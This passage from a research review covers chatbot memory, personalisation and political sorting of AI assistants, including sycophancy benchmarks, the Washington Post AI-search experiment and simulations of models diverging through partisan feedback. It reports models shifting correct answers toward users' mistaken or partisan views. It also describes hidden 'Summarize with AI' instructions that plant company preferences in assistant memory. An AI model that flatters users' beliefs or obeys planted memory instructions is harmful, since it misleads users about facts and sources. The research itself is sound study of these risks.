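2. Storage: it saves them as short notes, sometimes in a database that links related notes.
3. Retrieval: when a new conversation starts, it fetches the notes that seem relevant, or simply all of them.
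4. Insertion: it places the notes in the text that the model reads before it answers.

The model itself stays the same for everyone. Two users get different answers because the model reads different notes before their questions.

People rarely ask ChatGPT to save these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 notes from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without being asked. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 changes to ChatGPT's memory.

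OpenAI tells users that they control what ChatGPT remembers. They can read and delete the notes it saves, but OpenAI's documentation also says that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted. About half the notes that Dash and colleagues examined described a person's mental life, such as goals, beliefs or fears. Most of the notes (84%) were faithful to what the user had said.

A faithful note can still mislead if it leaves out the assistant's side of the conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST to test this. They took about 600 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality that had an accepted right answer. For each one, they generated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a related misconception. The model then answered the question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that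 one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. The main measure was

sycophancy rate = right answers that switched to the user's mistake / answers that were right without history.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it could read the whole conversation. With notes, the rate was 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2%, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0, the system that did worst overall. The rates were much lower on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

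Suppose a man says that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. A system that saves only the user's claims will record that he believes antibiotics cure colds. When he asks months later what to take for a cold, the model is given that belief without the correction.

Bensal and colleagues have good evidence for this. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant had originally supported the user (43.7%) or argued with him (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted his mistake, because he had said that himself. When the researchers replaced the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model recalled facts about the user at least as well as before. Much of the problem therefore comes from how these systems extract notes, and developers could fix that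 part without giving up memory.

Bias can also enter after extraction. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inserted notes written by the researchers before the user's question. In 200 of the tests, the notes included a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. The median model failed more than 97% of these tests, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. In another 200, notes about one part of the user's life could intrude on the answer to a question about another, and the median failure rate was 53%.

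Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three replies was bad, so these rates don't measure how often a user would see failures in daily life. But failures became much rarer when the researchers removed the notes, so the notes contributed to them.

Fetching fewer notes is a poor remedy because the assistant also loses notes it needs. An assistant that never brings up the nurse's politics may also miss that she is vegetarian. As the researchers made retrieval stricter, the failure rate on the tests of belief dropped from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions where memory should have helped rose from 20% to 97%.

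Outsiders can also tamper with an assistant's memory. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found hidden instructions from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. An assistant used to filter news could therefore favor a source that its user never chose.

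### Tone, emphasis, opinion and fact

These experiments measure several kinds of change, some of which damage common ground more than others. Suppose the nurse opposes the closure of the three libraries, her neighbour supports it, and both ask their assistants about it. The replies might differ only in tone, with hers more sympathetic. If they differed in emphasis, hers would begin with the children's reading groups and his with the council's deficit. If they differed in opinion, hers would call the closures a mistake and his would defend them. If they differed on facts, the replies might not even agree that three libraries had closed.

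The most direct evidence on tone and emphasis from a consumer product is a small study of ChatGPT, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, to tell it that the user held typically Republican or Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Replies to the "Republican" mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while replies to the "Democrat" more often mentioned democracy and the wider world. Even when the replies covered the same topics, their reasoning and vocabulary differed.

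The study used one older model, GPT-4o, and so few replies that chance may explain some of the differences. It also found that ChatGPT didn't always save political notes readily. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their statements up to ten times without ChatGPT saving any of them. It saved a note about abortion only after an eight-message discussion, but then saved the user's support for diversity programmes at the first mention.

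The perspective sycophancy that Jain and colleagues measured also mainly affects what answers emphasize. Both kinds of evidence suggest moderate effects, which matter mainly for whether people see the same information.

The evidence is strongest for matters of opinion, since Timoneda assigned the users' views at random and the gaps were several points wide. Companies want some of this tailoring. According to CJR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said its product should be politically centrist by default but users should be able to push it well to either side. A user who asks for a conservative assistant knows she has one, but Timoneda's users had not asked for one, and a real user in their position could not see that someone else was getting a different answer.

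Users also differ in what they reveal. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between a model that follows an opinion the user has stated and one that guesses the opinion from a stereotype because it has only a label, such as "conservative". Timoneda's users stated their opinions. An assistant that knows only that a user in Leeds votes Conservative might defend the library closures to her when she is campaigning against them.

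Changes in stated fact are rarer but do occur. Four of the six models told every user nearly the same thing about climate change, but the models differed more on vaccines. In an additional test with a single judge, answers on whether vaccines are safe and effective moved towards the user's view by 0.70 points for Grok, 0.61 for Gemma and 0.24 for DeepSeek with each step along the range of users, while those from GPT, Claude and Mistral barely moved. Across the whole range, the shift was almost three points for Grok and about one for DeepSeek. In MIST, notes about what the user believed also slightly reduced accuracy on medical and scientific questions.

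A model could have learned the answers to all of these questions in training. Questions about news are harder because the assistant must first find sources and decide which to trust, and a user's profile could affect both steps. As of April 2026, according to CJR, no study had directly tested how personalisation changes the news and sources a chatbot presents.

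## The Washington Post experiment with AI search

In autumn 2024, the Washington Post added AI answers to its website's search for some readers and kept ordinary search for the rest. By the researchers' count, readers with AI answers got more information on widely read topics and covered a greater variety of topics. A filter bubble should reduce both. But nearly all of the gain in shared information depends on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen. Also, nothing in the published description suggests that the system tailored its answers to each reader.

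### How readers got an answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers who first searched The Washington Post's site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The Post ran the experiment and gave them the data afterwards. It kept ordinary search for 26,639 readers and showed the other 10,922 an AI answer above the ordinary results. Readers were counted by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could be counted twice.

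The answers came from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

1. A reader types a question, such as "Will mortgage rates fall?"
2. The search engine finds articles in the Post's archive that are close to the question in meaning.
3. A language model receives the text of these articles and writes a short answer based on them.
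4. The page shows the answer, links to up to five of the articles, and then the usual list of results.

The Post released the feature to the public that November as Ask The Post AI. According to the launch statement, which Price (2024) quotes in *Experimental Research Tools*, the tool uses articles published since 2016 and doesn't answer if it can't readily find a relevant one.

The Post did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers to groups, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups also differed slightly before their first search. Lee and colleagues compared readers who started on the same day, and adjusting for the earlier differences barely changed the results. They did not preregister their analysis.

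### What counts as shared information

To find out what people read about, Lee and colleagues used BERTopic, a program that turns each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups articles with similar numbers. It produced 62 topics from 370,654 articles. The researchers dropped four, including routine weather forecasts, leaving 58.

An article can belong to several topics. If a reader opens one that is 60% about national politics and 40% about immigration, it counts as 0.6 of an item on politics and 0.4 of an item on immigration. An AI answer also counts as one item, and its topic shares are the average of the shares for the articles it cites.

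The researchers then ranked the topics by how many people in the control group had opened an article mainly about each one. They defined the top quarter, 14 topics, as shared information. These include abortion, immigration and national politics, but also cooking, housing and the Catholic Church.

Even the most widely read topic, Israel and Palestine, reached only 12.4% of the control readers who opened any article. If these readers chose their articles independently, the chance that two picked at random had both read about it would be about 1.5%.

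| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader, in items | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Readers who got any shared information | 37% | 55% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

Shared information per reader rose by 69%. The effective number of topics uses the formula that Wright and colleagues applied to chatbots' claims. The last two rows cover only readers who got at least two articles or answers.

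The experiment ran during a presidential election, which might have pushed everyone towards the same few subjects. But the effects were in the same direction when Lee and colleagues excluded up to ten political topics.

### How overlap and variety can rise together

Suppose Ann searches for a candidate and opens an article about politics, while Ben searches for mortgage rates and opens one about housing. Each has read about one topic, and they have none in common. Now suppose each also gets an AI answer. Ann's answer draws equally on articles about housing and health care, because the candidate has plans for both. Ben's answer draws equally on articles about politics and storms, because elections affect interest rates and storms affect the cost of insuring a house.

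| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | politics 1 | politics 1, housing 0.5, health care 0.5 |
| Ben | housing 1 | housing 1, politics 0.5, storms 0.5 |

To measure what two readers have in common, Lee and colleagues take the smaller of their two amounts on each topic and add these up:

overlap = Σ min(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the amounts that the two readers consumed on topic t. Ann and Ben's overlap rises from 0 to 1, half an item on politics and half on housing. The effective number of topics for each of them rises from 1 to about 2.8. Politics also falls from a half to three eighths of what they consume between them, even though both of them now know something about it.

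The example works partly because both people consume twice as much as before. Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, separated this "volume effect" from a change in the mix of what people consume. They studied a music recommendation service and found that its users came to have more in common for both reasons: they bought more music, and what they bought was more alike. (One of the researchers, Dokyun Lee, also worked on the Post study.)

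Washington Post readers with AI answers consumed more shared information because they consumed more overall. Their total consumption rose by 82%, with increases of 69% on the 14 shared topics and 95% on the other 44. As a result, shared topics fell from about 50% of the total to 46%.

People who learn about more subjects have more to talk about. But Lee and colleagues could not see what readers did away from the Post's site. If the extra searching replaced watching the evening news, some readers may have lost as much shared information as they gained.

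### Whether an answer on the screen counts as reading

The increase in reach disappears if only opened articles count, since shared information then reached 36.9% of readers with ordinary search and 35.1% of those with AI answers. The AI answers themselves account for 98% of the rise in shared information per reader.

The answers should not be ignored, since a person can learn from a summary without opening the article. Readers with AI answers spent an average of 167 seconds on search pages, against 105 seconds for the control group, which suggests that many of them read the answers. In another experiment, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), between 72% and 78% of the people shown an AI summary answered questions reserved for those who said they had noticed and read it. If a quarter of the Post's answers went unread, and those answers were otherwise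 like the rest, the rise in shared information would be about 52% rather than 69%.

It is harder to say how much an answer should count compared with an article. Answers made up 42% of the AI group's consumption in the main analysis, but only about 6% of the words in the articles and answers they were shown. People rarely finish long articles, so comparing word counts understates the answers' share of what people read. When Lee and colleagues counted each answer as half an article, the rise fell to about 35%. The increase seems real, but its size depends on a weight that nobody knows how to set. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis with other weights because the agreement with the Post keeps individual readers' records private.

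The gain in variety depends on the answers too. When only articles are counted, the effective number of topics was 4.58 for the control group and 4.61 for the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method also assigns an answer that cites five articles a mixture of their topics, even if the answer itself sticks to one subject, so it may account for some of the extra variety. Every version of the analysis showed an increase, but its size varied. The increase per reader shrank from 0.97 to 0.32 when the researchers refitted the topic model with a different random starting point, and grew to 4.22 when they classified the text of the answers instead of the cited articles.

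The measure of similarity between readers has a related problem. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did, and found that the average over all pairs of readers rose from 0.026 to 0.068. But a pair scored zero if either reader had no measured consumption. About 60% of the control group and 89% of the AI group had some, so both readers had some in roughly 36% of control pairs and 80% of AI pairs. This difference alone would have more than doubled the average. Among pairs in which both readers had some consumption, similarity rose if each article could have several topics and fell if each had only one.

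### One newspaper and one answer system

Everyone in the experiment searched the same newspaper, so two readers who asked about abortion both got Post journalism, whatever their politics. People who use AI search on the open web have no guarantee of getting the same source. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put the same 11,000 queries to several search systems and compared the 100 websites that each cited most. Google's ordinary results overlapped 68% with its AI summaries, but only 25% with a GPT model with web search. GPT relied more on encyclopedias and news organisations and almost never cited social media.

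The Post's readers also kept opening articles. They opened 19% fewer per search than the control group but searched 29% more often, so the number of articles opened per person rose by about 5%. After 14% of searches, readers next opened an article cited in an answer. On Google, people who saw an AI summary clicked a source cited in it on only 1% of visits, according to a Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite. The Post's subscribers may have been unusually willing to read further, or more likely to trust links to a newspaper they already read.

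The lack of tailoring matters even more for personal filters. As far as the published description shows, the Post's system answered a question the same way for everyone. The experiment therefore tested something like the chatbots that Matthews compares to network television, rather than the assistant that Bergstrom and Ogbunu fear, which would know its user and write only for that person.

The researchers also did not measure viewpoints or beliefs. An article about the harm done by an abortion ban and another about the case for one would both count as abortion coverage, so someone who read only the first and someone who read only the second would overlap completely on that topic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that overlap in topics does not show that people saw the same facts or viewpoints.

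### When people's own questions narrow the answers

Other experiments have studied how people search within a single topic, and their results are less reassuring. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial subject, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used ordinary search, and the others used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents, and each person made at least three queries.

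The researchers classified each query as favouring the person's existing view, opposing it or doing neither, then subtracted the opposing share from the favouring share. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for ordinary search, 15.0 for the chatbot without links to sources and 16.2 for the chatbot with them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation invites people to express opinions. One participant, for example, began a question about student debt by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

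Chatbot users showed no significant immediate change in attitude, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who had used ordinary search. But when everyone then read one article on each side, the chatbot users more strongly favoured the one they already agreed with.

A second experiment comes closer to a personalised assistant. Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a chatbot slanted either towards or against the view they had stated at the start, and compared the results with those of the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot. People's lean towards agreeable queries was 42.9 points with a chatbot slanted towards their view, 15.6 with the neutral one and 12.3 with one slanted against their view, so the opposing slant did little to balance their questions.

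Users of the agreeable chatbot did not give it significantly higher bias ratings than users of the neutral chatbot gave theirs. This supports Pariser's point that a filter bubble is hard to see from inside. It also suggests that tailoring could reinforce itself, if slanted answers lead to slanted questions. But the sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign all three groups at random from one pool. The evidence that the agreeable chatbot changed people's attitudes was only borderline.

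The way people word a question can narrow the answers they get, even if nobody has slanted the system. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. It found that people's beliefs influence the words they search for, and that those words then influence what they believe. For example, someone who thinks coffee is unhealthy is more likely to search for its risks. The link was weak to moderate, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.34, and most people weren't trying to confirm their beliefs. In the study where people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they had picked search terms to support what they already believed.

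To test the effect of search wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their searches. The same happened with ChatGPT, even though its answers also mentioned the other side. The difference disappeared when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same balanced results, whatever they had searched for.

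In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice held on to their original beliefs about caffeine at least as firmly as those who searched once. This may matter for the Post, where the share of searches followed directly by another search rose from 10% to 22% with AI answers. The experiment didn't record whether these follow-up questions favoured the reader's own view.

Changing the system worked better. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people use one of two versions of a chatbot to learn how age affects mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer, and they told the other to cover several perspectives. The broader answers changed people's beliefs, and people rated them just as useful and relevant. So an assistant could correct for narrow questions without annoying its user, at least on subjects like this one. Leung and Urminsky expect less benefit on political subjects where people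 resist changing their minds.

These findings are compatible with the Post's. AI answers can lead more people to the same subject while the questions people ask lead them to different sides of it. A count of topics would measure only the first effect.

### A test with personalised answers

Researchers could now test tailoring directly on news publishers' products. In December 2025, The Washington Post introduced an AI podcast that uses each listener's reading history to choose its subjects (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). In August 2026, the New York Post launched AI tools that include a chatbot and a personalised news briefing (Axios, 2026, *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot*).

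A good test would need three groups of readers: one using ordinary search, one getting AI answers that ignore who is asking, and one getting AI answers tailored to a profile of the reader. Comparing the two AI groups would show the effect of tailoring. The ordinary-search group is also necessary because tailored answers could leave readers with less in common than untailored answers do, but still more than ordinary search does.

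Readers in the third group would ask different questions as well as get different answers, and the researchers would have to separate the two effects. For every question, they could generate one answer using the reader's own profile and another using a stranger's, then show the reader one and store both. Any consistent difference between the stored answers would come from the profile, since the question was the same. The test should also run for months, to give the profiles time to develop and readers time to change what they ask.

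The researchers would then need to compare the claims in the answers, including which side each answer favours and which facts it leaves out. They could give readers a short quiz on what they had learned, and also ask what they thought other readers knew, which the Post's records could not show. Readers could also keep a diary of their other news sources, to show whether the answers had replaced a source they used to have in common.

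## How political sorting among users could drive AI models apart

Everyone who searched The Washington Post's site used the newspaper's own system. Elsewhere, people choose their assistant, and if liberals and conservatives choose different ones, they could get different information even if no assistant tailored its answers. The Manhattan Institute warned that people might seek out AI systems that reinforce what they already believe. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, add that users' choices could change the systems themselves. If so, the main chatbots might not stay similar enough for Matthews's comparison with network television to hold.

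Political sorting among users could drive AI models apart through a process called the centrifugal alignment spiral. Suppose two assistants are nearly identical, but one has a slightly more conservative image, so a few more conservatives choose it. Its developer trains the next version partly on feedback from its own users, and its answers shift a little to the right. The other assistant shifts to the left for the same reason. The difference is now easier to notice, so new users divide more sharply between the two.

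The spiral needs three conditions:

1. People's politics must affect which model they choose.
2. Feedback from different audiences must create lasting differences between models, on more than the exact questions that users gave feedback on.
3. People must notice those differences enough to let them affect later choices.

Any of these three conditions could fail. People may care more about price or quality than politics, and a company can balance its feedback before training on it. Törnberg and colleagues have evidence for the first two conditions and simulate what would happen if all three held.

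### Choosing a chatbot from one's own side

In a companion experiment, several of the same researchers had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and later choose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. Because the tasks came in a fixed order, this doesn't show that money made people more partisan, but they clearly still chose along party lines when paid for accuracy.

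In addition, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates for each group imply that about 77% returned when they could see brand names and 65% when they could not. Brand loyalty therefore explains only part of this. People may also have had good reason to return if they had liked the model's answers.

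He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied how using a chatbot from their own political side affects people. They built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One was instructed to express left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning news sites, and the other had equivalent instructions and limits for the right. Each bot had to call a headline true, false or unverifiable, and to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes if possible. The participants' instructions did not explicitly label the bots liberal and conservative, but they listed examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Coloured badges in the bots' answers also marked each cited source as left-leaning or right-leaning.

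In the first study, 412 people used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two. Among them, 88.8% of liberals and three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

Conservatives who chose the right-leaning bot got slightly less accurate labels. Across the two studies, it correctly labelled 80 to 86% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones, compared with 88 to 91% and 90 to 91% for the left-leaning bot. He and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each headline, on a five-point scale, before and after using the bot, but did not test what they knew afterwards.

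| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, bots assigned | Change in trust, bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly followed the bot's verdict on a headline whichever way the bot leaned politically. The bot's politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline unwelcome to the reader's side. Trust in such headlines rose less if the reader saw the bot as politically distant.

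People with opposing bots usually moved towards the same correct answer, which is good news for agreement on facts. The one small exception was trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. Liberals and conservatives started with similar trust in these headlines, but after bots they had chosen themselves gave them correct verdicts, conservatives trusted the headlines slightly less than liberals did.

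The result also depends on how the researchers built the bots. Both bots had to consult fact-checkers. A company selling a chatbot to one political side might not require this, especially if its customers distrust fact-checkers. People also believed many of the bots' wrong verdicts, so a less careful bot could have done real harm.

### Training two copies on opposite audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback can drive models apart by taking two copies of the same model and giving them feedback from opposite audiences. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, which record how Democrats and Republicans answered.

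1. The model wrote eight candidate answers to each of 500 questions on which the parties differed most.
2. Fifty simulated users judged the answers to each question. For one copy about 90% of them were Democrats, and for the other about 90% were Republicans.
3. Each simulated user preferred the candidate answer with the most support in his or her party and rejected the one with the least.
4. A training method called direct preference optimisation made each copy more likely to give the preferred answers and less likely to give the rejected ones.

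The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions, again chosen because the parties disagreed strongly about them. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs of each model, the copy that received mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers. If the direction were random, the chance of this result for a given model would be 1 in 32.

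This was a stress test, so its results are not estimates of how fast real assistants are drifting apart. The models were small, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 90/10 split was deliberately extreme. The users were simulated and more uniform than real partisans. If 55% of Democrats favoured one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of the questions, and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

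Some of the divergence may also be random. The researchers did not check this by training pairs of these three models on the same mix of feedback, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than their size.

The differences sometimes spread to subjects that were not in the feedback. Törnberg and colleagues divided the political questions into four areas, such as economic policy and foreign policy, and left one out of training at a time. The two Qwen copies still gave different answers to 39.8% of the questions in the omitted area, or 33.7% with a different prompt. Mistral's differences followed party lines reliably only on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's varied with the subject and the wording. So an assistant that learned from conservatives' reactions to its answers on taxes might also change what it tells people about immigration, but this depends a good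 deal on the model.

User feedback has already changed a commercial assistant in a way its developer did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT far too agreeable, days after releasing it. According to *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the company said it would rely less on short-term feedback. The update did not push ChatGPT towards a political party. A slow political drift would be harder to notice, particularly for users who liked it.

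### How the loop works in a simulation

No experiment has followed real users and real models through repeated rounds of choice and training. Törnberg and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 users and four models, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The models start close to the centre, with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user gives each model a score:

score = −α × |user's position − model's position| + ρ

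Here α is how much users care about political fit, and ρ is a bonus for the model the user chose last time. In the main simulations α is 4 and ρ is 0. The chance that a user picks a given model is

exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the models.

Suppose a user at +0.4 has only two models to choose from, at +0.1 and −0.1. The scores are −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 and −4 × 0.5 = −2.0, so she picks the nearer model with probability

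exp(−1.2) / (exp(−1.2) + exp(−2.0)) ≈ 0.69.

If α were 1, the probability would be only 0.55. Habit can matter more than politics. Törnberg and colleagues derive a bonus of 1.99 from the 71% who returned to an earlier favourite. With that bonus, a user who last picked the more distant model would switch to the nearer one with a probability of 0.23.

Each model then moves 5% of the way towards the average feedback from its users and 1% of the way back towards the centre. Suppose half of all users are at +0.4, half are at −0.4, and their feedback matches their positions. The model at +0.1 attracts 69% of the right-leaning users and 31% of the left-leaning ones, so its audience averages 0.69 × 0.4 − 0.31 × 0.4 ≈ 0.15. This is to the right of the model, which moves to about +0.102. The other model moves the same distance to the left.

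These steps are tiny, but each makes the two audiences slightly more different. In this two-model version, the models would keep separating until they reached about +0.26 and −0.26. If α were 2, the right-hand model's audience would average only about 0.08, closer to the centre than the model itself, so both models would move back towards the centre and the difference between them would fade.

The full simulation has the same kind of threshold. Small differences between models grow only if users care enough about political fit, and models respond strongly enough to feedback, to overcome the pull towards the centre. When the differences do grow, the models mostly keep their starting order. Their initial and final positions had a correlation of 0.97, so an accident of early reputation could decide which assistant becomes the conservative one.

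To check that feedback was causing the divergence, the researchers let users choose models as before but assigned their feedback to models at random. This removed most of the divergence. Divergence also decreased with a stronger pull towards the centre and increased with habit.

It is unclear which side of the threshold real users are on. The 19.9-point gap in the choice experiment could mean that people react strongly to small differences between models or weakly to larger ones. It implies an α of about 4 if people place two rival models at +0.05 and −0.05, but only about 2 if they place them at +0.1 and −0.1. The smaller gap, from the initial task, implies an α between 1 and 2. The main simulations therefore assume that users are near the politically sensitive end of the plausible range.

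The simulation also assumes that people respond to the differences that feedback creates, but nobody has tested this assumption. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a simple experiment in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which.

### Pooling the feedback

If separate feedback drives models apart, they should stay closer together when they share some of it. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

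| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Without pooling, the two audiences are 90% and 10% Democratic, a gap of 80 points. The gap falls to 40 points if half the feedback comes from a common pool, and to zero if all of it does. With no gap, training pushes both copies in the same direction. The copies still differed on 3.8% of questions, probably because each received its own random sample from the pool and training is partly random.

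The researchers ran each condition only once. In a related test with apparently the same settings but a different random seed, the copies with separate feedback differed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%. Individual figures could therefore be off by several points, but that variation is much too small to explain the drop from 31.9% to 3.8%.

A company can easily pool feedback across its own models, but users in the choice experiment sorted themselves between companies. To counter this, OpenAI and xAI would have to share data or train towards a common reference set, even though each would gain from pleasing the users it already has. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared datasets, common tests and independent audits, and think governments may have to help set them up.

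A company could also balance the feedback it already collects. If 90% of its users were Republicans, it could count each Democrat's feedback nine times as much. However, the few Democrats who chose a mostly Republican product might not resemble other Democrats.

Pooling also requires someone to decide whose preferences to include. If the pool mirrors the population, a minority could lose an assistant that reflected its views and get one that reflects the majority's. On questions of fact, a common pool would give people the same answer but wouldn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

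### Division inside one model

A company could avoid losing either side by giving each user the answers they prefer. Conservatives and liberals would then have less reason to choose different assistants, and the spiral might never start. But two people using the same assistant could get answers as different as those from rival assistants.

Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on an equal mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with every example stating the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24% of new questions, compared with 3 to 4% for Qwen. The results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. Mistral had shown the least division between separately trained copies but showed the most within a single model, and Qwen showed the opposite pattern. This might be a real trade-off, but it could also be chance, since each of the three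 models was trained this way only once.

The feedback in this experiment was balanced, so pooling it would not have been enough to prevent the division. A model can learn a different answer for each group if the training data show who gave each piece of feedback.

When one model gives different users different answers, the division is also harder to see than the division between Grok and Claude, whose answers anyone can compare. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary study of 160 ChatGPT users by the Algorithms+Elections Project, found that turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The two kinds of division could add up if people choose an assistant that suits their politics and it then adapts to them.

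### Sorting and partisan products in 2026

The clearest evidence of sorting in everyday use comes from X, where people can ask either Grok or Perplexity's bot to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

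People who request fact-checks in public are probably more political than most chatbot users. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Even if these users choose chatbots along party lines, most people still get their election news elsewhere.

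Some of the sorting seems to follow a product's image more than its content. In 2025 Musk was already promoting Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, yet PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite “anti-woke” branding* describes a test of ten divisive statements in which Grok answered much like GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a survey in which Americans judged political answers from the main models available by late summer 2025 and rated Grok the most left-wing. A product's reputation alone could therefore divide the audiences and start the spiral.

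By 2026 Grok's answers were more distinctive. In a Washington Post test that June, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. In the Swedish election study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other five models. This was the lowest average of the six, and Claude's was 0.82.

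Just before the US midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

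Ordinary users would probably not have seen these recommendations, because Convovo used developer interfaces, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). Even through the developer interfaces, the models refused about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Grok's choices may also have depended on what it found online, since a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused each of the three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races.

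Timoneda found that between two versions, Grok stopped following liberal users' views on abortion but still followed conservatives'. The spiral could produce such a shift, but so could a decision by Grok's owner, and nothing published shows that user feedback was the cause. Pooled feedback will not help if a company wants its model to favor one side, because the company has no reason to use it.

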